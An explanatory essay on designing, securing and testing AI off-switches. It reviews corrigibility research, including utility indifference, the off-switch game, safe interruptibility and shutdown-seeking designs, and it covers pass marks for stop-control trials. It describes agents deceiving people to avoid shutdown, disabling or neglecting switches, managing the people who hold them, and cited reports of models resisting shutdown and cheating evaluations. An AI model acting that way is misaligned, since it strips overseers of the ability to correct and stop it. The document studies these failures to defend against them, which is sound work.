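- The cloud company keeps a way to isolate one customer's agent without shutting down the rest, and agrees in advance whose request it will accept.

A small firm may both deploy an AI system and run it day to day. I suspect problems are more common when different organizations do these jobs, for example when a bank deploys an agent, a contractor runs it overnight, and the contractor's staff have to wake someone at the bank for permission to stop it. The contract should let the contractor's staff stop the agent without asking.

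### Choosing between open and restricted access

Access to the off-switch should be open where stopping the system is safe and causes little disruption, and restricted elsewhere. To apply this rule, the designer compares the harm from extra needless stops with the harm from waiting for an authorised person.

A needless ten-minute halt of the retailer's customer-service agent costs about £14. Suppose that letting every employee press the button causes 100 more such halts a year, at a total cost of £1,400. If a serious fault costs £2,000 a minute and an employee loses 15 minutes finding a supervisor, the delay costs £30,000. A single serious fault every twenty years would then justify letting everyone press the button.

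An agent that adjusts drug doses on a ward is different, because a needless stop could injure a patient. Only trained staff should be able to halt it, while visitors and other employees get an alarm that reaches those staff immediately. The hospital then needs to have an authorised person within reach on every shift, including at 3 a.m. and while the usual nurse is on a break. It may be able to let anyone on the ward use the button if pressing it instead keeps each patient on a dose that a doctor has approved as safe and calls a nurse, because a needless press would then do little harm.

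For the retailer's agent, access could look like this:

| Person | What they may stop | Identity check | May they restart it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Their own conversation | None beyond the open chat | Yes, their own conversation |
| Someone the agent has emailed | Further emails to their address | A link unique to that email | Yes, by the same link |
| Any employee | The whole agent, by a controlled stop | A device already signed in | No |
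| Shift supervisor | The whole agent, including an immediate stop | A device already signed in | Yes, after finding the cause |
| Developer's engineer on call | The model's service to this retailer | A separate account with the developer | Only with the supervisor's agreement |

People outside the company can stop only what affects them directly, so a competitor who clicks the link in an email only stops the agent from contacting one address. If an employee halts the whole agent unnecessarily, the retailer loses a few minutes' trade. Nobody listed in the table can remove or alter the controls alone. That should require two named people, neither of whom can approve the change through the agent.

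## Checking that the AI system leaves the control usable

The retailer's access rules determine who may stop its agent, but they only help if the button works when somebody presses it. An agent with broad permissions could make the button ineffective during ordinary work, for example by deleting the script behind it while clearing disk space or by starting a helper that the button doesn't stop. Perez also reports that some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, which shows that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common.

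Since 2015, researchers have tried to design an agent that has no reason to interfere with its off-switch. They usually model the agent as a program that picks the action with the highest expected *utility*, a number that scores outcomes. Saying the agent "prefers" an outcome means only that the outcome scores higher. Language models fit this description loosely, so the results below are more useful for finding weak points in a design than for predicting what a particular product will do.

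### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set at least four conditions for a corrigible agent:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- it doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- it tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers;
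- it preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates new agents.

A reviewer who presses the button and sees the agent halt has checked only part of the first condition. The repair condition matters a great deal for access because a broken stop button can look normal until somebody needs it, and the agent may be the first to notice the fault.

Soares and colleagues then study a simpler case, an agent with one shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, pass this behaviour on to any agents it creates, and otherwise do its job. It must not prevent or cause the pressing of the button.

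An agent that is rewarded for shutting down on command can still score higher by deceiving people so that they don't press the button. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing its work and 2 for shutting down on command, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If it leaves people alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it deceives them, which lowers its score for finishing to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3.

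Raising the score for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent now has an incentive to get itself shut down. Leaving people alone gives it 15, while a one-point trick that raises the chance of a press to 90% gives it 18.9. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent, if it can't press the button itself, might deliberately cause harm so that somebody else presses it.

Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent still gains by influencing people and will search for methods that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

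### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Soares and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong, sets the two scores equal so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the button:

*U* = *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*]

*U*<sub>N</sub> scores the agent's normal work, and *U*<sub>S</sub> scores a proper shutdown. *a* is whatever the agent does before anyone decides whether to press the off-switch, and E is the expected value. The correction *f*(*a*) adds the *U*<sub>N</sub> score the agent would expect from carrying on and subtracts the *U*<sub>S</sub> score it expects from shutting down.

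In the first example, *f* is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses. Deceiving people lowers the value of its work to 9, and the correction then makes both outcomes worth 9, so the agent does better by not deceiving them.

Unfortunately, the correction also removes any reason for the agent to keep the button working. Suppose the retailer's agent can answer 100 customers an hour, or 101 if it takes over the memory that the stop program uses. The designer has set *U*<sub>S</sub> to deduct a million points for a failed shutdown.

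| | Leaves the stop program alone | Takes over its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, *U*<sub>N</sub> | 100 | 101 |
| Shutdown, *U*<sub>S</sub> | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction, *f* | 100 | 1,000,101 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 101 |
| Total if nobody presses | 100 | 101 |

The agent breaks the switch by taking its memory to serve one more customer. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this trade however small the gain in work and however large the damage to shutdown. In their example, an agent writing the software for a building site's heavy machinery won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines halt on command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar point about the button itself, since the agent may have another use for its parts or computing power.

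The formula also has a less obvious flaw. It makes the agent choose as if nobody will ever press the button, so the agent can gain by arranging for a press whenever things go badly. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the only outcome without a press is heads, so the formula gives that plan a score of 10. An agent like this would take reckless gambles and have itself shut down after every loss.

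*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that utility indifference can work under certain conditions. The agent's best plans must already leave the human watchful and able to stop everything, including any other agents the agent has created, and caution must have no downside. These conditions assume much of what a designer would want the method to provide.

### The off-switch game

A different approach gives the agent a reason to value the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a game in which the agent tries to maximise the human's utility but isn't sure what the human wants. The agent can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

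Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off gives 0.
- Deferring to a perfectly informed human gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The agent does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

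The agent's incentive to defer weakens as it grows more confident in its action or trusts the human's judgment less. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.9, so that acting at once has an expected value of 7 and deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 9. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the expected value of deferring falls to 9 − 11*e*. When *e* is above about 18%, the agent expects to serve the human better by acting at once.

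Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI system should sometimes withhold its off-switch, as when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. That is sensible for the car, but the agent is a poor judge of who should have a switch. For example, an agent that is wrong about whether an oven is safe may also be wrong to deny the switch to a child who smells smoke.

An agent that is too unsure of what people want keeps asking them and gets little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of options the agent has. They also assume that the agent can learn what the human wants only from whether she presses the switch. If the agent had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

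Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection two years earlier. Uncertainty helps only with mistakes that the agent can recognise. For example, programmers might tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing their displeasure. The agent might study which drugs make people feel most satisfied, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off before it had administered them. It would be uncertain about how to maximise satisfaction, but would not doubt the goal itself, which is where the programmers went wrong.

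### When the human may not reach the switch

The off-switch game assumes that the human is always there to decide. Most of the failures described so far, from the OpenClaw inbox to Knight Capital, happened because people couldn't or didn't stop the system in time. A small addition to the game, not in the original paper, accounts for this.

Let *p* be the probability that the human reaches the switch in time, and suppose the action goes ahead unless she stops it. A good action still earns 10, because nobody needs to intervene. A bad one now does its damage with probability 1 − *p*. The value of deferring becomes

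0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 × (1 − *p*) = 6 − 8(1 − *p*).

The value of deferring falls to 0 at *p* = 0.25. Below that, the agent should switch itself off, because not acting is safer than relying on a human who will probably arrive too late. The designer can avoid this problem by requiring the agent to get approval before it acts. Then, if nobody answers, only the benefit is lost, and deferring is worth 6*p*.

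| Chance of reaching the switch in time | Action goes ahead unless stopped | Action waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0% | −2 | 0 |

Approval is better here at every *p* below 100%, because the action is harmful on average. For the action that is good nine times in ten, going ahead unless stopped is worth 7 + 2*p* and waiting for approval is worth 9*p*. If *p*, the human's chance of answering in time, is below about 78%, an agent that has to wait for approval would do better by bypassing the human. Slow approvals therefore give the agent a reason to avoid asking, as they do with employees.

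An agent of this kind also has less reason to preserve a switch that is harder for the human to reach. In the original example, deferring to the human, with the action going ahead unless she stops it, is worth 8*p* points more than acting without a switch. That is 8 points if she always arrives in time and 0.8 if she does so one time in ten. If maintaining the switch takes 1 point of effort, the agent will do so in the first case but not in the second.

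These calculations treat switching off as harmless, which is wrong for an agent that adjusts drug doses. They also require an estimate of *p*, which the agent shouldn't supply. The surrounding program can check whether any authorised person is signed in and pause the agent if nobody is.

### When the human knows less than the agent

Even a human at the switch may not know enough to use it well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the agent each see only part of the situation.

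In their example, an agent helps someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code gives 0, and running it gives these payoffs:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

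If the agent always asks, the human does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. But old code is fairly safe on either version, so if the agent runs it without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The agent then bypasses the human on old code, even though the human is perfectly rational and the two have the same interests.

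Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. If the human knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't, the agent never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, giving the agent less, or letting the two exchange a limited amount can make the best-performing agent defer less often.

A reviewer therefore shouldn't count a more detailed monitoring screen as evidence that an agent will wait for instructions. The screen is still worth having, since more information never lowers the best average payoff the human and agent can achieve. Forcing the agent to ask every time would lower the payoff by 0.75 points in this example. Doing so is probably still worthwhile in practice, because the game assumes the agent shares the human's goals, and a person at a real switch can't be sure that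 it does.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent may also learn from experience to avoid its off-switch. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives rewards and repeats the actions that earned more. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for using a short corridor, but staff stop it there half the time and it earns nothing. A long corridor always earns 8. A robot that averages its rewards learns to expect 5 from the short corridor, so it starts taking the long one, away from the staff who stop it.

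In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked which learning methods avoid this. They call a system *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that people can't interrupt the system constantly while it learns, because it would then never find that behaviour.

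Whether a training method is safely interruptible depends on how it updates its scores. Q-learning rates a move by the best action available afterwards, whatever the system did next, so a forced stop doesn't lower the rating. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, provided the system explores enough. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that followed, even if it was forced. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that Sarsa and policy-gradient methods aren't safely interruptible as they stand, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this. This matters for language models because developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods.

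A company that trains its agent on records of past work should therefore check how it scores the runs that staff halted. Scoring them as failures teaches the agent to avoid being halted. Leaving them out can make a reckless strategy look excellent, because if staff halt every run that is failing, only the successes count. This is the same flaw as in the coin-and-arm example. It is safer to score what the agent did before the halt and ignore the halt itself.

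Safe interruptibility means only that interruptions don't distort what a system learns. A safely interruptible agent may still break the switch by accident and has no reason to repair it.

### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley (2025), in *The Shutdown Problem*, argues that the difficulty isn't specific to any one formula. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to be either pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, by causing or preventing the press. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference, because it can usually tell whether continuing would achieve more than stopping.

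The more patient an agent is, the more reason it has to interfere with its off-switch. Suppose that interfering with the button loses an agent 1 point today and that staying in operation gains it 0.1 points a day. If the agent counts only the next five days, interfering gains it 0.5 points, which is less than the point it loses. If it counts the next thirty days, interfering gains it 3 points and is worthwhile. People want patient agents for long projects, and those agents have the most to gain from controlling their own shutdown.

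The theorems don't show how strong the incentive is in a real system. As Perez notes, Thornley leaves open whether the agent would always lose more than it gained by manipulating the button. A designer can influence both the loss and the gain by giving the agent short tasks with a fixed end and denying it access to the program behind the button.

Thornley proposes giving the agent *incomplete preferences*, so that it doesn't rank stopping sooner against stopping later. This differs from indifference, since someone indifferent between a job in law and one in medicine would take whichever paid £10 more, but £10 wouldn't decide the matter for someone who can't compare the two. An agent with incomplete preferences of this kind wouldn't give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that capable systems gain from weakening human control, but concedes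 that his argument doesn't apply to such an agent. However, ordinary training may not produce these preferences, and the agent would still need some other reason to keep the shutdown button working.

### Obeying the order and leaving people able to give it

An agent can obey every stop command and still keep people from giving one. The retailer's agent might pay its most doubtful refunds at 3 a.m., or report them in a log too long for any supervisor to finish. Testing only whether the button works would not reveal this.

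Carey and Everitt distinguish *obedience*, which means that the agent shuts down when told to, from *vigilance*, which means that the human gives the instruction when she should. Vigilance depends partly on what the agent lets her see and do. They call the combination *shutdown instructability* and show that if it holds, the agent shuts down when appropriate, people keep their autonomy, and the user is not harmed. Shutdown instructability comes closer to practical accessibility than the other formal definitions because it covers whether the human gives the instruction as well as whether the agent follows it.

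Keeping people vigilant is much harder than getting the agent to obey, because people are poor at watching for rare events and the agent has to predict what will keep them alert.

Clark argues that even an agent that truly values human welfare may gain by managing the people who hold the switch. It has no reason to harm humanity, but it can make an override less likely without hurting anyone, for example by making itself indispensable. If its goal is the total welfare of a million customers and five employees hold the switch, those five are 0.0005% of the people it counts, so even a serious loss to them barely affects the total. People would then still have the power to stop the system but never effectively use it.

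The argument applies only to agents that treat their goals as settled and see no value in correction, and Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such agents are. An agent with this incentive also may not act on it. But an agent could take the route he describes without sabotaging anything, and companies already make their services indispensable for ordinary commercial reasons.

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposes making access to the off-switch one of the agent's goals. His *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) scores an agent separately on five goals, in order of priority: deferring to people, "switch-access preservation", truthfulness, limiting its side effects and doing its task. Switch-access preservation means keeping the off-switch working and within people's reach. The retailer's agent would no longer take over the stop program's memory,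 because answering one more customer couldn't make up for losing access to the switch.

Utility indifference allows an agent to neglect its off-switch, and scoring the agent on whether the switch stays accessible addresses this directly. The weakness is that access is hard to define. If the score records only whether a working button exists, the agent can score well with a button three menus deep. A designer would also have to measure how long real people take to use the button, and the agent may then find ways to improve the measurement without improving access.

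### Ranking shutdown above everything else

Nayebi's order of priority puts shutdown ahead of the task, which raises the question of how much more weight shutdown should have. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that no ordinary bonus for obedience is large enough.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each task and 100 for obeying a stop command. It obeys with five tasks left, because 100 is more than 50, but with eleven left it gains more by ignoring the command. Raising the bonus to 1,000 only moves the limit to 100 tasks. An infinite bonus would always outweigh the task points, but the agent could then no longer tell good work from bad, since infinity plus 10 is the same as infinity plus 20.

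Their solution is a *lexicographic* score, which ranks the agent's options by obedience and uses task performance only to break ties. No number of completed tasks can then outweigh a stop command, and the agent can still choose sensibly between tasks when nobody has told it to stop. The obedience score has to depend on the instruction, so that when people want the agent to continue, continuing scores higher and the agent has no reason to shut itself down.

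Shutdown suits this treatment better than most rules do. An absolute ban on killing might stop a robot from ever driving a car, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. "Shut down when told" is a far clearer rule, and Benavoli and colleagues think people can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. The solution depends on that preparation, because an agent with this score will stop even if no safe state exists.

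Soares and colleagues had already noticed that an agent may spend its resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down if nothing else can outweigh protecting that ability. A rule that only requires obeying an actual command avoids most of this, but it gives the agent no reason to maintain the button before the command comes. The agent called Ash shows another danger, which is that an agent that puts shutdown above everything else will give an impostor's command the same priority.

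It isn't clear how to build such an agent either. Benavoli and colleagues show that learning the ranking from people's choices is unreliable, because an agent trained mostly on cases where people wanted to stop may learn to favour stopping. They suggest building the ranking in, but leave open how to do it.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes a similar approach based on duties. The agent may prefer to stay on, but it has one duty not to interfere with the button and another to comply when someone presses it. This avoids the delicate balancing that utility indifference requires. The paper acknowledges that the agent will be motivated to look for loopholes in its duties, the same objection that Soares and colleagues raised to penalties.

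Other researchers would make shutdown the agent's main goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, imagines an AI system inside two sandboxes, closed environments that limit what it can do. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an off-switch lies just outside it. A system that can't break out of the inner sandbox pursues its secondary goal of useful work, while a dangerously capable one breaks out and turns itself off. The system might instead behave badly so that people shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, maintain that their version of the proposal can overcome this objection.

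The human side looks weaker to me. Conitzer asks whether developers whose system had switched itself off would study what happened or just make the switch harder to reach. He also points out that methods which rely on people to order a shutdown need people who judge the system well and act on that judgement, even while profiting from the system.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers describe the behaviour they want in a document and train the model towards it, rather than installing any of these formulas directly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives human oversight priority over the model's other values during the current period of AI development. It asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems. Claude may object openly and decline work it considers wrong, but it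 shouldn't resist through deception, sabotage or escape.

Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has directed its models not to pursue self-preservation or the evasion of shutdown as goals of their own. For agents that work with some independence, it also calls for a shutdown timer, a time or condition at which the agent must stop until the user renews its permission. The timer is more useful to a deployer because conventional software can enforce it.

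Both documents cover more of Soares and colleagues' conditions than a rule that only required obedience would, but they state what the developers are aiming for. A deployer can reasonably choose a model partly for its developer's stated norms, but shouldn't record those norms as evidence that the stop works.

### A halt that doesn't need the model's consent

None of these methods guarantees that today's agents will leave the control usable. The proofs concern simplified agents with known scores, and nobody can extract a comparable score from a language model. The off-switch must therefore use software that stops the agent whatever the model outputs, and the agent's accounts must not have permission to change that software.

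For the retailer, this means the agent can't edit the stop program or its list of authorised staff. The stop program has its own reserved memory, so the agent can't use that memory to answer another customer. Only a separate program can start subordinate agents, and it registers each one with the stop program before giving it any credentials.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but is restricted from doing so, because a sufficiently intelligent one may find a way around restrictions that looked solid. This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone for very capable systems, but it gives little reason to leave them out. A designer who has no reliable way to give an agent the right disposition still has to be able to stop it.

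Corrigibility and external controls also back each other up. Suppose the external stop fails in 2% of attempts, and the agent ignores a direct request to stop in 10%. If the failures are unrelated, both happen in only 0.2% of cases. If the agent can disable the external stop whenever it is uncooperative, both could fail in as many as 10% of cases, which is no better than relying on the agent alone. The benefit therefore depends on preventing the agent from disabling the stop.

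A corrigible agent also does things that no external control can force it to do. During a controlled stop, it can finish or reverse the refund it is working on and give staff an accurate list of what remains. When staff block refunds, it doesn't send gift vouchers instead. If it finds that the stop program has crashed, it tells somebody immediately, before anyone needs the program.

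## Testing the control and setting the pass mark

The retailer now has a specification, a list of who may stop its agent, and a stop program that the agent can't change. Someone still has to press the stop button to check that the agent halts. The reviewer should decide beforehand what result counts as a pass, because a team that has spent a month building the button will find reasons to accept a poor result.

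A company, a customer or a regulator could choose among five tests:

- *documentation check*: the maker's documents describe a halt control;
- *maker's demonstration*: the maker shows the control working;
- *user trial*: ordinary users stop the system within the time budget, under realistic conditions;
- *harm limit*: the harm done before the halt stays below a set amount;
- *model test*: the model complies with an instruction to stop and leaves the control intact.

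| Test | What a pass proves | What it misses | Who could run it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation check | The maker has described a control | Whether it works and whether anyone can find it | Anyone with the documents | A few hours |
| Maker's demonstration | The control has stopped the system in expert hands | Untrained users, poor connections, later versions | The maker, ideally with a customer or auditor watching | About a day |
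| User trial | People like those tested can stop the system in time | Harm that builds up faster than the time budget assumed | The deployer or an independent laboratory | Dozens of people's time and a safe copy of the system |
| Harm limit | The whole arrangement keeps the tested harm small | Harms that nobody put into the trial | The same people as the user trial | Little extra if combined with the user trial |
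| Model test | The model cooperated in the situations tried | New situations, and whether a person can reach the control | The developer or a specialist evaluator | Computing time and specialist staff |

### What thirty agents document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is close to a documentation check of thirty prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Its compilers read public documents, tried the products' interfaces where they could, and asked the developers for corrections, but ran no experiments. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that carry out tasks autonomously had none: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Those four may still have a stop button, since the index records only what its compilers could find, and only four of the thirty developers sent substantive comments.

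On certain business platforms, the only documented options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so a firm with one faulty agent has to halt the working ones too. Staufer and colleagues also found that people using two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, can't easily intervene between sending a request and the end of the task.

Only three of the thirty products were found to have documented third-party testing of any kind. A buyer can learn that most of these products have a stop, but almost nothing about whether an outsider has tried it. The documentation check is still worth making because it takes so little effort, and a buyer who finds no stop in the manual knows what to ask before signing. It is also the easiest test to pass without improving anything, since a maker only has to add a sentence to the manual.

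### The maker's demonstration and failure rates

A demonstration shows that the mechanism can work under conditions the maker chose. Perez recalls that Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, but a maker can mislead a customer without being dishonest. The engineer who built the stop button knows where it is and will probably press it on a fast connection while the agent is doing something simple. A customer can make the demonstration much more informative by picking the moment, asking for a busy system, and bringing someone who has never seen the product to press the button.

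Machine makers also have to show how rarely the mechanism will fail. ISO 13850 requires the control circuits behind an emergency stop to reach at least performance level c or safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), according to the clauses that IDEC quotes. Two companion standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 respectively, define these grades partly by the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the stop unable to do its job. Performance level c allows one to three per million hours, and SIL 1 allows one to ten. If a machine ran continuously, its emergency stop would fail this way about once in 38 years at three per million hours, and about once in 11 years at ten.

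The chance that a stop button won't work when pressed also depends on how soon somebody discovers a failure. If the button fails at a rate of three times per million hours and staff test it once a year, a failure will on average have lasted six months when they find it, and a press at a random moment has about a 1.3% chance of doing nothing. Testing it every month cuts that chance to about 0.1%.

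Software usually breaks because somebody has changed something, not because it has worn out like a switch, so a failure rate calculated from its parts is a poor guide to its reliability. Frequent testing helps even more with software than with switches. Every morning, a script can start a harmless dummy agent, send a stop command along the usual route, and check that the dummy has ended. If an update has broken the stop, the company finds out within a day instead of at the next annual review. But the script tests only the mechanism. Neither it nor a performance level can show whether a frightened employee would find the button.

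### How many trials are enough

In a user trial, a tester makes a copy of the agent misbehave while employees do their ordinary work, and times how long they take to halt it. The employees may know that a trial will happen that month, but not when.

If 59 people try and all succeed, this supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above 95%. At a rate of 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 4.8%, and it would be smaller at any lower rate, so a run that long is unlikely enough to rule those rates out. If one person fails, it takes 93 trials to support the same claim.

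| Success rate to support, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The reviewer has to set the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. A team that plans 59 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93 trials gives itself a second chance to pass. Under that procedure, a control that works only 95% of the time would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

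Planning for 93 trials from the start makes a good control less likely to fail the test. A control that works 99% of the time would fail the 59-trial version about 45% of the time, because one person failing by chance is enough to fail the whole test. It would fail the 93-trial version about 24% of the time.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Fifty-nine presses by one engineer on the office network support a claim only about that engineer on that network. Somebody who has stopped the agent once will be quicker the next time, so each person should count only once. This is the main reason user trials are expensive.

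The sample also has to include the users, devices, hours and network faults that a real emergency might involve. Suppose one halt in ten is attempted from a phone that is switching between networks, and the control always fails there, so it works at most 90% of the time. A trial of 59 people that reflects this mix is almost certain (99.8%) to include at least one of those failures, but a trial run only on office computers will include none, and the control will pass.

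A good overall result can hide poor performance under particular conditions. If only six of the 59 trials take place at night and all six succeed, they support only the claim that the night-time success rate is above 61%. A company that depends on the control at night needs to run more night trials or limit the harm the agent can do at night.

### Counting the harm as well as the seconds

A user trial relies on the time budget, which is based on an assumed rate of harm. To check that assumption, testers count what the agent did before it halted and compare the result with the harm limit. An inbox owner might stop her agent within the budget and still find that one command had deleted every email older than two weeks.

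A control can also fail the time budget but stay within the harm limit. If deleted emails go to a bin that the agent can't empty, an owner who takes ten minutes to stop the agent has missed the time budget but lost nothing. Slowing an action or making it reversible can help a designer meet the harm limit, but not the time budget.

On its own, though, the harm limit is easy to meet by luck or by choosing a mild fault for the trial. A company that bears little of the harm may also set the limit too high. For a regulated service such as banking, the regulator should set the limit, or at least approve it.

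One trial can provide both measurements, since a tester timing the halt can also count the emails. A system should have to pass on both, unless the specification says the harm can be undone and somebody has checked this.

### Testing the model and its permissions

The model test is the hardest to interpret. Perez cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. It found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it. During OpenAI's test that month, the agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to evade the automated scorer grading them. These findings make a clean result less reassuring, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in ordinary work, though neither finding shows that models pretend to accept shutdown.

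A bad result is much more informative than a good one. If a model disables its off-switch in one simulated run out of a thousand, the developer learns that the danger is real. A thousand clean runs are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, especially if they repeat the same ten scenarios.

A *permission test* is a better way to check that the agent will leave the control intact. The tester signs in with the agent's own credentials and tries to defeat the stop by ending the stop program, editing the list of authorised staff or starting a helper process that the program doesn't track. If the system blocks every attempt, the agent can't use those routes either, whatever its disposition. The test takes a specialist perhaps half a day. People will overlook some routes, so the tester can also instruct a capable model to look for a way round the stop on a safe copy of the system.

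### What algorithmic traders have to test

Firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union must already maintain and test a halt control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires each firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Compliance staff, who work separately from the trading desks, must at all times have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact with someone who does.

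The testing duties are more detailed than anything in AI law:

- Every year, the firm tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.
- Every year, it tests its continuity arrangements, which include a policy for using the kill functionality and a way to shut down trading without disrupting the market.
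- Periodically, it tests how people contact each other, including outside trading hours, so that those with enough authority "may reach each other in time".

The stress test and the contact test would both suit AI agents. A stop command may have to queue behind the agent's own traffic, so a control that works when traffic is light may be slow at the busiest hour. A company can also easily check whether its on-call engineer answers the phone at 3 a.m.

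The rules have gaps that a designer of halt controls shouldn't copy. Alerts must appear within five seconds, but the regulation sets no time limit for a person to respond and press the control. Cancelling unexecuted orders does nothing about shares already bought, which caused Knight Capital's losses. The stress tests must not affect live trading, so they can't show that the live control works.

A rule doesn't ensure that firms test properly either. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked ten firms' compliance with the British version of these rules in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, reports that most of the firms understood their obligations, but compliance varied significantly, with shortcomings in areas including testing and deployment. Firms mostly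 assess themselves under the EU regulation, so occasional outside checks matter a good deal.

### Shutdown drills

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes regular fire drills on live systems, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It compares these drills to the test messages that Washington and Moscow send every hour to check their emergency hotline.

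Ten minutes a year is about 0.002% of the time, which most customers could tolerate. A live drill would show, more convincingly than any exercise on a copy could, that developers can stop and restart their services. It would also show customers which of their systems have no fallback.

The hotline comparison makes the proposal seem less disruptive than it is, because a test message interrupts nothing. Shutting down every service at once would also remove any substitute a customer had arranged with another developer, so staggering the drills would be safer. Five minutes is too short to reveal a fallback that works at first but fails after an hour, so hospitals and banks would still need their own longer drills. And if everyone knows the minute in advance, prepared engineers will press the button on schedule, and the drill won't test whether they can notice a problem and decide to shut the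 system down. Announcing only the week would partly fix this.

It makes sense to penalize companies for skipping a drill, but not for a shutdown that fails during one. Drills are meant to find faults, and fining companies for failures would give them a reason to rehearse only what they already know works.

### When a pass expires

A pass applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator. It treats the 2017 regulation as still in force and lists changes after which firms should consider retesting, including changes to kill-switch logic or alert triggers, a new supplier, and the retraining of a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

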